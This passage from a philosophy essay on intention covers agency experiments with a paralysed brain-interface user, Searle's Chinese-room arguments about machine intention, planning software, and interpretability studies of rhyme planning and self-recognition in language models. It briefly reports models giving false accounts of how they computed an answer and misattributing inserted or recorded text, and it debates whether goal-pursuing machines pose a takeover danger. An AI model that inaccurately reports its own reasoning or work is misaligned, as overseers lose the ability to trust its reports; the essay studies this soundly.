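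Feeling the correct movement mattered somewhat more to him than seeing it (68.9 against 52.2 per cent). But feeling it was not necessary, since he nearly always felt in control in the first experiment, where he could tell only by sight whether the movement was correct. The result may not hold for other people, because he could sense the position of his shoulder, elbow and wrist but not of his fingers, and he may have learned to recognise movements from the tingling of the stimulation on his skin. Sight alone can also disturb the sense of control. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, used a non-surgical interface and found that people felt less in control when the feedback did not match their decoded brain activity.

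Serino and colleagues also found that activity in the man's motor cortex reflected the intended movement only at first. Once his muscles had moved, it resembled the actual movement more than the intended one. A device that reads the motor cortex may therefore not be reading a person's intentions.

*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the man squeezed a ball whenever he chose, and a tone sounded 300 milliseconds later. The researchers could leave out any part of this sequence. They left out the intention by stimulating his muscles at a moment he had not chosen, and the movement by switching off the stimulator when the computer detected that he was trying to squeeze. Using a clock like the one in Haggard's experiments, he reported when he had intended to squeeze, when his hand had moved or when he had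 heard the tone. The experiment took about 35 hours over 12 sessions.

When the participant intended to squeeze and his hand moved, he judged that his intention came 71 milliseconds before the movement. When his hand moved without his intending it, he judged that the movement came 171 milliseconds later than when he had intended it. When he intended to squeeze but his hand stayed still, he judged that the intention came 199 milliseconds earlier than when his hand moved. So an intention and the resulting movement seemed closer together in time to him than his judgments of each alone would imply.

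His hand failed to move only after he had formed the intention, so the failure can't have changed when he formed it. It must have changed his later estimate of that time. His reports, which he gave at least two and a half seconds after the event, are therefore partly reconstructions. They measure when he thought he had formed the intention, which may not be when he formed it.

The trials without movement closely resemble the case of the hospital patient with the strapped arm. The man meant to squeeze the ball and his brain produced the usual activity, but his hand did not move. He had no difficulty saying when he had intended to squeeze. Like other cases of total failure, these trials seem to favour Searle over philosophers who identify intention in action with the action itself.

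Noel and colleagues compared his reports with the activity of his brain cells. On average, activity in the motor cortex rose within about 120 milliseconds of when he said he had intended to move. But the computer's output already differed between intended and unintended movements 1.1 seconds before the hand moved. Perhaps he intended to move before he was aware of intending to, or the early activity was only preparation for an intention he had yet to form. We can't tell which from these measurements, which are correlations from one very experienced user.

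*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* reanalyses the data from both experiments and adds data from healthy volunteers, who used an interface with electrodes on the scalp. It concludes that brain rhythms before a movement affect how much in control a person feels. If so, the sense of control depends partly on the person's state before any feedback.

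In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (2021), Caspar, De Beir and colleagues taught people to control a robotic hand by imagining movements. Someone who has learned this can intend to close the robotic hand while keeping her own hand still. She then intends a movement of something she has never felt from the inside, although she uses her familiarity with her own hand to bring it about.

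### Whether there is a feeling of agency

These experiments assume that people have a feeling of control, which some philosophers doubt. *From action intentions to action effects* observes that people rarely have a clear experience of controlling what they do, but readily notice when something goes wrong. For example, a cyclist may not feel that she is controlling her bike, but she notices the loss of control when her brakes fail.

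Tim Bayne thinks the feeling of control is real and is a kind of perception. On his view, people have a sensory system that detects their own agency, much as they have one that detects damage to their limbs. His evidence includes anarchic hand. Mylopoulos repeats a neurologist's story about a patient whose left hand snatched her brother's ice cream at dinner while she begged it not to embarrass her. Bayne says she disowned what the hand did because she experienced it as something happening to her, without the usual experience of doing it.

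Mylopoulos replies that an experience of passivity when things go wrong would not show that people experience agency when things go right. People feel pain when they are injured, but it doesn't follow that they feel painlessness the rest of the time. The patient's denial may have come from noticing that she could not stop the hand and that it was doing what she did not want, rather than from any special experience.

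Bayne also argues that the feeling resists belief, as perception does. Two lines in an illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length, and he expects that the patient would still feel that she did not control the hand even if she came to believe that she did. Mylopoulos points out that nobody has tested this. Beliefs can also resist other beliefs. Someone who accepted an expert's proof that one plus one is not two would probably still think that it is.

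Her main argument is that a sensory feeling must belong to some sense, and no sense is suitable. Proprioception is the obvious candidate, but Penfield's patients made movements that looked just like actions, and so presumably felt the same in the joints and muscles, without being aware of acting.

The psychologist Chris Frith has suggested an answer, based on the fact that people cannot easily tickle themselves. When volunteers stroked their own palm with a foam-tipped rod, it felt less tickly than when an experimenter did it. Frith and his colleagues proposed that the brain predicts the sensations its own commands will produce and dampens them. Patients with schizophrenia who believed that outside forces controlled their movements did not show this difference between their own touch and the experimenter's. So perhaps an action differs from a passive movement in that the person feels it only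 faintly rather than at full strength.

Mylopoulos objects that these experiments concern the touch on the palm, not the feeling of the moving arm. She also describes an experiment in which people judged how loud a tone was. They always caused the tone themselves, but it sounded quieter when they *believed* they had caused it than when they believed they had not. That suggests the belief may come before the faintness. Frith's proposal also has trouble explaining Fried's patients who felt an urge to move. They felt something they would not have felt in a passive movement, and there was no movement for them to feel faintly.

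Mylopoulos denies only that a *sensory* experience makes people aware of acting. She allows that acting may feel distinctive in some other way. In *The feeling of agency hypothesis* (2015), Thor Grünbaum disputes the claim that the comparator produces any distinctive experience. He argues that the experimental results are no more likely on that claim than on the simpler view that the comparisons are largely unconscious and produce no special feeling. Reddy (2020), in *The Explicit Sense of Agency*, likewise concludes that experimenters record a judgement when they ask people about their agency.

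The results from the paralysed man illustrate the problem. He knew which movement he had been told to make, and he could see or feel which one the hand made. He could have answered every question by comparing the two, without relying on any feeling of control. The trials in which sight and touch conflicted are harder to explain this way, because he gave different answers to the same kind of feedback. But he was also less confident of his answers in those trials, so he may simply have been unsure what the hand had done.

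The sceptics are right that the experiments do not establish a distinct feeling of agency, but the experiments have not shown that there is none. Searle's contrast between raising one's arm and having a surgeon raise it remains hard to describe without mentioning some difference in experience. That experience of acting does not have to be a sensation like an ache or a tickle, since he thought it presents a movement as caused by the experience itself, and aches and tickles do not do that. His theory of intention could still hold if the experience did not exist, because he allowed that people can have intentions in action without it.

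### From the sense of control to intention

People can feel that they have moved when they have not, and they can control movements without noticing. The first result does not show that intention is a feeling that the brain produces by itself, and the second does not show that intention has nothing to do with awareness.

The man who thought he had spoken had an experience of having acted without making any movement. But such an experience is not an intention to act, and his question about what he had said suggests that he had no intention to speak. If so, his case counts against identifying intention with an experience of this kind, because he had the experience without the intention. The false experiences of movement do show that experiencing oneself as moving need not depend on sensation from the limb.

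People in the line-drawing experiment failed to notice how they were carrying out their intention. They knew that they were drawing a line to the target, just as a walker knows that she is crossing the street without knowing the angle of her knees. The belief theory requires only that they believe they are doing what they intend to do, and they did believe that. The patients who moved without realising it when surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex are no better examples of unconscious intention, since there is no sign that they intended to move.

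Mylopoulos also describes an experiment that comes closer. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues (2003) hypnotised volunteers and told them that a pulley was lifting and lowering their left arm, when in fact they were moving it themselves. If the volunteers intended to move it, they had an intention in action while believing that they were doing nothing, and both the strong and the weak belief theories would be false.

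But it is not clear that they intended to raise their arms. If someone had asked one of them why she was raising her arm, she would presumably have answered that she wasn't, the pulley was, so by Anscombe's test the movement was not intentional. Searle, who accepted unconscious intentions, could say she had one. The experiment can't settle which of them is right, because it measured brain activity and what people believed, and Anscombe and Searle disagree about whether such a person has an intention at all.

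The comparator model also leaves out some actions, such as Mylopoulos's example of multiplying twelve by thirteen in one's head. This seems to involve no motor command, and so no predicted sensation of movement to compare with an actual one. A person who does the calculation plainly intends to do it, and she may well feel that she is the one doing it. If so, her intention can't consist in the kind of control that the model describes, and any feeling of doing it must have another source.

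## Arguments over whether a machine can intend

A pocket calculator can multiply twelve by thirteen, but few people would say that it intends to. Searle denied that a computer could intend anything just by running a program. He based this on an argument about minds and brains that is separate from his analysis of intention.

Searle's analysis concerns what an intention represents and what has to happen for it to succeed, and it doesn't mention neurons. Suppose a warehouse robot stores an order to move a box to bay 4. If the robot moves the box because of that order, its program marks the order "fulfilled". If a worker has already moved the box, the program marks it "no longer needed". The order counts as fulfilled only if it caused the result, which is roughly what Searle's causal self-reference requires of an intention. He would still have denied that the robot intends anything, because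 the stored order has meaning only for the programmers. A philosopher could accept either Searle's analysis or his view of the robot while rejecting the other.

### Intrinsic, derived and "as if" intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions are about something. When Anscombe's shopper intends to buy butter, his intention is about butter regardless of how anyone else interprets it, so Searle calls its intentionality intrinsic. The word "butter" on the shopper's list is also about butter, but only because people use the word to mean butter. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* calls this derived intentionality and explains that, for Searle, it depends on the intrinsic intentionality of the mind.

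People also say that water running downhill is trying to reach the bottom. This is a metaphor, since the water isn't about anything, not even in the way a word is. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle calls such descriptions "as if" ascriptions and finds them harmless unless someone takes them literally.

People describe computers in both ways. The figures on a calculator's screen have derived intentionality because people read them as numbers. For Searle, saying that the calculator is *trying* to work out a sum is only an "as if" ascription. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) suggested that people talk this way because tools extend their purposes. They say that an automatic door knows when to open, for example, because they installed it to open when someone comes.

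### Giving the program a body

In the thought experiment that made the 1980 article famous, Searle sits in a locked room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols that he can't read. His written answers to questions in Chinese are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, or for intentionality of any kind.

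One reply, which Searle heard at Yale, was that the program would have real understanding if engineers put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could walk about and hammer nails. Searle answered that adding causal connections with the world to the program means giving up the claim he was attacking. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. When the robot's arm goes up, he has not intended to raise it. He also fails Anscombe's test for intention, since he doesn't know he is raising the arm.

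But the question was whether the *robot* intends to raise its arm. Other critics had said that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, leaving no part of the system outside him. He gave the same answer for the robot, but it is weaker there because the man can't memorise a camera and arms, so they would remain outside him.

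A robot might also have sensors in its joints that register the angle of each elbow, as proprioception does for people. Searle, inside the robot, would receive these readings as more symbols to match. His argument therefore does not support the view that computers lack intentions because they lack bodies. He also did not think that mental states need signals from the limbs. In the lectures, he cited the pain that amputees feel in missing limbs as evidence that the crucial step in causing a mental state happens inside the head.

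### What would satisfy Searle

Searle thought a machine could think, since he took human beings to be biological machines. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990), he even allowed that people might one day build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. Two years later he added that any such machine would need the brain's power to cause consciousness, just as an aeroplane has no feathers but shares with birds the power to overcome gravity.

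Searle held that other mental notions, including intentionality, make sense as mental only through their relation to consciousness. He allowed for unconscious intentions, but only if they could become conscious, so on his view a machine that could never be conscious would have no intentions.

The comparison with aeroplanes also exposes a gap in Searle's position. Engineers know what lift is and can measure whether a wing produces it. Nobody knows which of the brain's powers produce consciousness, as he admitted, so nobody can check whether a computer has them. If his argument works, it shows that running a program isn't enough to give a computer intentions, but it leaves open whether the hardware has the powers that matter in brains.

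Searle sounded more certain in 2014, when he reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes his verdict that such machines have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" and so will not rise up and kill us. A participant in the online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* quotes another passage, in which Searle grants that consciousness is irrelevant if we only want a computer to fly aeroplanes or win at chess. He thought it did matter if we fear malicious machines, because then the malice has to be real.

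This argument seems wrong about the danger, even if it is right about malice. If a computer can beat people at chess without really wanting to win, another could presumably pursue a harmful goal just as effectively without wanting to do harm.

### A robot that raises its arm

Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Wittgenstein's question to a robot and asks what is left over when you subtract the arm's going up from the robot's raising it. A technician may lift the robot's arm to check its alignment, or a short circuit may jerk it upwards, just as a doctor may lift a patient's arm or a seizure may jerk it. In neither case does the robot raise its arm, so something is left over when it does. If this is an intention, robots have intentions, and if it is something else, Searle was wrong that intention distinguishes an action from a mere movement.

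Hauser recognizes that Searle could easily reply that robots act only in the sense in which the wind acts when it uproots a tree. More happens in that case than the tree's coming up, but the extra element is a cause, not an intention.

Hauser thinks that robots do more than this. Suppose a robot raises its arm to flip a switch and turn on a light, and the light alerts a prowler. The robot's program is for turning on the light, not for alerting prowlers, so we can distinguish what it does on purpose from a side effect, just as we do with people. Hauser's other example is his desktop computer, which prepares his printer when he gives the print command. Because the printer is to the east, the computer also sends electric signals east, but it would still prepare the printer if he moved it to the west. Similarly, Searle's walker is going to Hyde Park on purpose, though he is also moving toward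 Patagonia.

Searle could reply that the walker *knows* which of these he is doing. *Intentionality, consciousness, and subjectivity* (Natsoulas, 1992) traces Searle's restrictions on intrinsic intentionality to his conviction that the aspect under which a mental state represents something must be "manifest". Presumably nothing is manifest to Hauser's computer. But this reply again depends on consciousness rather than on anything specific to intention.

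Searle also warned that if we credit computers with purposes, we'll have to credit water with them too. Hauser replies that people already distinguish literal descriptions from joking ones. "DOS recognized the print command," said of his computer's operating system, sounds literal to him, while "DOS erased my files because it hates me" is plainly a joke. He groups robots with young children and animals, which act voluntarily but don't deliberate, and he does not conclude that robots are morally responsible.

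Keith Gunderson replied in *Movements, Actions, the Internal, & Hauser Robots* that such robots do act, but lack the mental properties that their actions seem to indicate. People are convinced that these machines aren't conscious, and Gunderson took the robots to show the "dementalizability" of acts, meaning that something can act without a mind. He thus accepted the second half of Hauser's dilemma, on which intention isn't what makes something an action. Hauser (1994), in *Propositional Actitudes*, answered that what the robots do is good initial evidence that they have mental properties. He thought appeals to consciousness were "empirically too vexed and theoretically too ill connected" to outweigh that evidence.

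Hauser had made a related objection to Stevan Harnad, who wanted to extend Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can converse like a person. Harnad's version would also test whether a robot can perceive and move like a person. But Harnad held that only private experience is evidence of consciousness, and that no behavioural test makes it even probable that a machine thinks. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, argued that these views conflict with Harnad's proposal, because adding a body to the test can't improve it if behaviour is no evidence of thought.

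Hauser is right that consciousness is a poor test in practice, since there is no agreed way to detect it in a machine. But initial evidence can become less convincing as we learn more. Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to ascribe intentions to a robot that behaved just like a person, if we knew nothing else about it. He thought we should stop once we learned that it was following a formal program. His argument is persuasive for Hauser's printer, because a few lines of code explain everything the computer does with it.

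### Whether programmed purposes are enough

A coin-sorting machine shows what is missing from the printer example. The machine drops coins into trays by diameter. It would put a coin in the same tray whatever its date, so it sorts by size and not by date, in the same sense that Hauser's computer prepares the printer and doesn't send signals east. But nobody thinks the machine intends to sort by size. The shopkeeper bought it to sort coins by value, and if it puts a foreign coin of the right diameter among the pound coins, that is a mistake only relative to what she wanted.

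The same may be true of the computer. If it sends its signals without checking what is at the other end of the cable, it would send the same ones to a lamp. Only the programmer's purpose makes sending them "preparing the printer". By contrast, a robot that noticed the light was still off, tried a second switch and fetched a new bulb would be responding to whether the light was on. Its behaviour would give us a reason to say that turning on the light was its own goal, and not just ours.

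Getting its goal from someone else wouldn't stop the robot from intending to achieve it. An employee whose boss tells her to photocopy a report still intends to photocopy it, so a purpose can come from someone else and still be one's own. But the comparison doesn't prove that the robot has intentions, because the employee understands the order and could refuse.

Lynne Rudder Baker gave a different argument in 1981, which Berkich reconstructs in *Machine Intentions* (2018). She held that to intend to do something is to think "I shall do it" and endorse the thought. This requires a first-person perspective that no description can replace. Oedipus, for example, could demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he was demanding his own capture. Baker argued that no amount of third-person information about a machine would give it the thought "That's me", and she concluded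 that computers cannot act.

Berkich replies that her standard is too high even for people. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger climbs a tree without first thinking about himself climbing it. Berkich prefers Davidson's account, in which someone acts with an intention when a favourable attitude and a belief cause the action in the right way. The agent must be able to represent itself somehow, but it need not be self-conscious. For example, in a factory with ten identical robot arms, a robot has to send commands to its own arm, but it can do this without thinking anything like "That one is me."

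Baker also assumed that a machine has only the information its programmer supplies. Berkich compares such a machine to a toy car that follows a route cut into a plastic disc. But robots can learn from their surroundings and change how they behave. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the obstacles and chose their own routes. Berkich calls this intention-formation of the crudest sort, and admits that someone still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires. Davidson's account also leaves out intentions for the future, such as the committee member's intention on Monday to vote on Friday, so we need an account that includes them to cover a rover that has settled on tomorrow's route.

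### Intention as commitment in software

Computer scientists took such an account from Bratman. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned his planning theory into formal logic. An agent chooses some of the possible futures to aim at, and commits itself to them by having what they call a persistent goal. In plain words, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

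1. it believes that *p* is not yet true;
2. it has the goal that *p* will be true later; and
3. it will not drop this goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

A further version lets the agent drop the goal if its reason for having it disappears. An intention to do something is then a persistent goal to have done it after believing that one was about to do it. This excludes the case of Chisholm's nephew, who didn't believe he was about to kill anyone when he ran over his uncle. But the definition requires only that the belief come just before the action, not that it cause the action, so it has at least as much trouble as Searle's formula with the climber whose hand goes numb just as he begins to let go.

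On this definition, Nora can intend to make ten copies without believing that she will, because she doesn't believe it is impossible. Oddly, she couldn't fully carry out that intention unless she came to believe, as she started writing, that she was about to make ten. The definition doesn't mention feelings, bodily or otherwise.

Other researchers built programs with separate records of beliefs, desires (or goals) and intentions, known as belief–desire–intention programs. Michael Georgeff and colleagues developed an early one in the 1980s and tried it on faults in the Space Shuttle's thrusters. Such a program typically repeats a cycle:

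1. It updates its beliefs from the latest information.
2. It looks for plans that suit its goals and its beliefs.
3. It adopts one of these plans as an intention.
4. It carries out the next step.
5. It drops any intention that it has achieved or now counts as impossible.

If a delivery robot of this kind finds a door locked, it keeps the intention to deliver the parcel and looks for another way in. David Kinny and Georgeff tested how firmly a program should stick to its plans in a simulated world where targets appeared and disappeared. Programs that rarely reconsidered their plans did better when the world changed slowly, while programs that frequently reconsidered did better when it changed fast. These results support Bratman's claim that commitment helps an agent with limited time to think but can be overdone.

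Calling a record an "intention" doesn't make it one. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", and advised them to try a name like "G0034" and see whether they were still impressed. Belief–desire–intention programs do fairly well on this test. Whatever we call the record of the parcel, it persists, rules out conflicting plans and starts a search for means, which are the effects by which Bratman identified an intention. But he was describing creatures that already have beliefs and desires, so a critic can still ask whether the program's "beliefs" are really beliefs.

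### When it is useful to ascribe intentions

Daniel Dennett thought the question of whether a machine can intend had no deep answer. In his standard example, a chess computer, nobody could predict the next move by tracing the currents in its circuits, but a good player can often do so by assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes him as saying that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system.

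List finds this too dependent on the observer. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence that a system has goals and beliefs, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. The evidence is strongest when we can't do without the intentional explanation. Searle used the thermostat to ridicule the idea that simple machines have beliefs. By List's standard, we don't need to suppose that a thermostat believes the room is cold, because we can explain everything it does by describing a switch that responds to temperature.

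List also requires that the system's goals make a difference to what it does. If the committee member hadn't intended to vote for the motion, she wouldn't have raised her arm. Given that intention, she would still have raised it if circumstances had been slightly different. Her exact brain state is a worse explanation of why she raised her arm, because she would probably have done so even if a few neurons had fired differently. On List's view, we should ask whether an AI system's behaviour depends in the same way on its goals and representations, or only on the details of its algorithm.

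Searle thought that learning about a machine's program should make us stop attributing intentions to it. List thinks that explaining a system's behavior at one level doesn't rule out explaining it at another. We don't stop believing that people have intentions when we learn about neurons. Searle would reply that neurons cause mental states and programs do not, but nobody knows how to test that claim about causal powers. List has the stronger argument here, though only about what counts as evidence. He doesn't claim that any current system has free will, and he accepts that a chatbot that contradicts itself from one conversation to the next may lack stable beliefs.

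Even successful prediction may not be evidence of *intention*. A chess program that works out its move afresh each turn has the goal of winning, in Dennett's sense, but it carries no plan from one move to the next. To show that a program had an intention in Bratman's sense, we would need to see it keep to a plan when a slightly better one became available.

Other philosophers reject the whole approach. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) defends the view that only living creatures can literally have psychological states, and that behaviour has its psychological significance partly because a living thing produces it. On this view, even a robot that behaved exactly like a person would not literally have intentions. The view doesn't require bodily awareness, though, since something can be alive without feeling anything, as an oak tree presumably is.

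### What each theory requires of a machine

A text-only program's lack of limbs doesn't settle whether it can intend. Someone who pictures the Eiffel Tower on purpose intends something without intending to move, and a program might likewise intend to finish a proof. The belief and planning theories allow this if the program has the right states and they guide what it writes. Whether existing systems have such states is largely a question for experiments.

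McDowell's theory is harder to apply to machines because he explains intention as a form that willing takes in animals that can reason about what to do. One would first have to decide whether anything other than an animal can have a will.

A strict bodily-awareness requirement, on which an agent must consciously feel its body whenever it has an intention in action, would most clearly rule out machines. But it would also imply that Ian Waterman doesn't intend to lift a cup with an arm he cannot feel. Many ordinary robots would meet a looser requirement that the agent's control system use information about its body.

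| Theory | What a system would need | Text-only program | Software agent that uses tools | Robot with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Causal powers like those by which brains produce consciousness, and a state that succeeds only by causing what it represents | Running the program is not enough | Not enough; tools only add more symbols | Not enough; sensor readings are more symbols |
| McDowell | A will, the ability to reason about what to do, and a grasp of its own progress | Could intend to write something, if it has a will | Could intend a longer task, on the same condition | Its intention could be in its movements, on the same condition |
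| Belief theory | Beliefs about its own actions that guide those actions | Possible, if it has such beliefs about what it is writing | Possible, if it has such beliefs about its task | Possible, with or without sensation |
| Planning theory | Commitments that persist, exclude conflicting plans and prompt a search for means | Possible for as long as a plan goes on guiding the text | Possible, and easier to test, because tasks last longer and meet obstacles | Possible; the body is not essential |
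| Strict bodily awareness | Conscious feeling of its own body while acting | No | No | Only if it consciously feels its body; sensors alone are not enough |

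## What tests of current AI systems show about intention

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. A model writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating. In principle it could do this without representing how a sentence will end.

Researchers can check whether it does by reading and changing the model's activations, the long list of numbers it computes for each word it processes. Some patterns of activation go with particular words or topics. Experimenters can change these patterns more precisely than a surgeon can intervene on a patient. For instance, they can suppress the pattern for "rabbit" and see what the model then writes.

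### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A pattern for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed it, the model ended the line with a different rhyme, "habit", and changed the words leading up to it.

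Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reports that when the researchers added the pattern for a chosen word in 25 poems, that word appeared in the new line 70 per cent of the time. When they made this change at different points in one poem, it worked only at the line break. They found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model often writes without such a plan or their tools missed some of the patterns.

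Claude therefore had a state that represented a word and caused the model to write that word. This is much of what Searle requires for an intention to succeed, but he also thought that an intention represents itself as causing the action. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that similar patterns in the Qwen-3 family of models seem to represent a word whether or not the model is planning to write it. If so, the content of such a state is just *rabbit*, not *this state causes me to write "rabbit"*.

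Someone who follows Kelly and keeps the causal condition out of the content won't object to that. But *rabbit* also isn't something to do, as *I vote for the motion* is. The state resembles a plan because of its effect on the line, and Bratman would identify a plan by that kind of effect.

### Whether the model uses the plan

Hanna and Ameisen point out that predictable outputs don't show planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, an observer could predict its later outputs from its activations, although counting by twos takes no planning. They say that a model plans a word only if some internal state causes it both to write that word and to prepare for it.

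Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on sentence openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an accountant", a model has to write "an" before it gets to "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", whereas the largest wrote "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that required it. Suppressing the internal patterns for words like "accountant" made the models less likely to write "an", and strengthening those patterns made them more likely to write it where they had previously failed. The models therefore prepared for a word before writing it, but only one word ahead.

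Tests with rhymes gave a weaker result. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme patterns at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words they wrote before it made the new rhyme no easier to reach, as if the models had selected the last word in advance but improvised most of the way to it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In the largest model of each family, Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B was much affected. It used the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, an average over just five pairs of poems, with rates ranging from 40 to 90 per cent between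 pairs. The other models still relied on the last word of the first line for their rhyme.

In those other models, the information at the line break matched what followed but didn't guide it, like the detective's list of what the shopper buys. Only in Gemma-3-27B did the information guide what followed, as the shopper's own list guides the shopping.

Results from smaller models also differ on where any planning happens. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that a pattern for words rhyming with "night" was active at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, but a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B was not active there. Jacopin seemed to reproduce the Anthropic result in two even smaller models. In one poem, adding a pattern for "around" raised the probability of that word from about 5 in 100 million to 46 per cent, but only when it was added at the last position in the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word.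 Jacopin later reported that the same change at the line break has no effect in these models, which looks more like choosing the next word than planning the end of a line.

Some models therefore plan rhymes some of the time. Hanna and Ameisen found that this planning increases with model size. The largest Qwen-3 model whose activations they examined had only 14 billion parameters, so their negative results may not hold for larger models.

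### Disowning an inserted word

Software can write part of a model's answer for it, which researchers call prefilling. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study that Anthropic first published in 2025, used prefilling to ask whether a model keeps track of what it was going to say. The test went like this:

1. The researchers showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind.
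2. They replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread".
3. They asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually replied that the word was an accident.
4. They repeated the conversation, but this time added a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it was processing the original sentence.
5. They asked the same question again. The model was now more likely to say that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

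The researchers used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Neither adding a pattern for some other word nor adding the "bread" pattern after the inserted answer had the same effect. They also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence accurately, in case the added pattern had overwritten the sentence. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models they tested, and weaker or absent in others.

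The study concludes that these models sometimes compare a word with what they were earlier prepared to say, instead of working out from the text what they would have said. In a human, the equivalent would be Penfield secretly preparing a patient's brain for a movement before producing it, and the patient then claiming the movement as his own. The human motor system is thought to make a similar comparison between predicted and actual feedback, but it does so during the movement and can use the result to correct it. The model answered afterwards, when asked, so the experiment tests something closer to judgements of responsibility than to the sense of control.

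The added pattern did not cause the word "bread" to appear, because the researchers would have inserted it anyway. The model accepted the word because it matched an earlier state. By Searle's standard, even if that state was an intention to say "bread", the model did not carry it out, just as Ann did not carry out her intention to leave when her friends carried her from the room. The man whose arm someone else raises whenever he tries to raise it would also wrongly think he had done it himself, so the mistake doesn't show that the model lacks intentions. But the test gives no reason to think that the model's states refer to their own causing.

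It is also unclear whether the earlier state counts as an intention. Adding a pattern for "bread" may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" seemed a reasonable answer. The model would then be judging whether the word fitted the conversation rather than remembering what it had been going to say. It copied the words accurately, which shows that it had not misread them, but it could still have been misled about the topic.

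The study calls the earlier state an intention because the model's predictions of its own next words determine its answer. Velleman might agree, since he thought an intention was an expectation that makes itself true. But a model can make the same kind of prediction about the user's next words, which it neither produces nor intends. To count as an intention on Velleman's theory, the prediction would also have to represent itself as leading to its own fulfilment, which the study didn't test.

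### Recognising one's own work

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used longer insertions. They asked models to choose between two options, for example independent and big-budget video games, and then inserted text arguing for the option the model normally rejects. When asked whether it had written everything in its answers, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on the method of insertion. It never disowned unaltered text. When the questions were more explicit, it caught up to 95 per cent of one kind of insertion.

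Opus 4.5 also often returned to its usual preference while claiming the inserted text as its own. In other trials it disowned the text but followed it anyway. Together, these two combinations made up between 32 and 40 per cent of trials. The people who drew lines on a tablet likewise corrected their hand movements without noticing. A system can evidently correct for a disturbance without being able to report that one occurred.

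When the model does deny writing a text, it may be relying on clues. Wang and colleagues gave models records of long programming tasks and asked whether they had done the work. The testing software had accidentally left hidden formatting tags in some of the records. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its answer, and removing them changed the results substantially. Anscombe said that people know what they are doing "without clues". Someone who recognises her diary by a coffee stain may be right that she wrote it, but she doesn't know it in the way Anscombe meant.

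Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of the successful work it had done. When Opus 4.5 read records of an AI system behaving badly, it said 88 per cent of the time that the behaviour was not its own. That was correct, but there were no comparable records of Opus 4.5 behaving badly to test it on, so it might have disowned its own bad behaviour too.

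### What models say about themselves

A person's word is usually good evidence of what she intends. If the committee member says she is raising her arm to vote, we need a special reason to doubt her. But when we ask a model whether it has intentions, there are several reasons not to rely on its answer.

Models learn from text in which people constantly describe their intentions, so a model could produce fluent statements of this kind whether or not anything inside it corresponded to them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* therefore requires that a model's report be accurate, that it depend on the state it describes, and that the model not have inferred that state by reading its own earlier answers. Accuracy alone is not enough because a model may, for example, say "I am a language model" only because training taught it to.

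Models also give false explanations of what they have just done. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total while separately working out the last digit. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. People give false explanations too, but someone who has just done a sum in her head can usually say something true about how she did it.

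The best evidence that models can report accurately on their internal states comes from an experiment in which the Anthropic researchers told a model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. Under the best conditions, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept only about 20 per cent of the time, but it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so it had not simply become more agreeable. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything but mentioned the ocean in the same answer.

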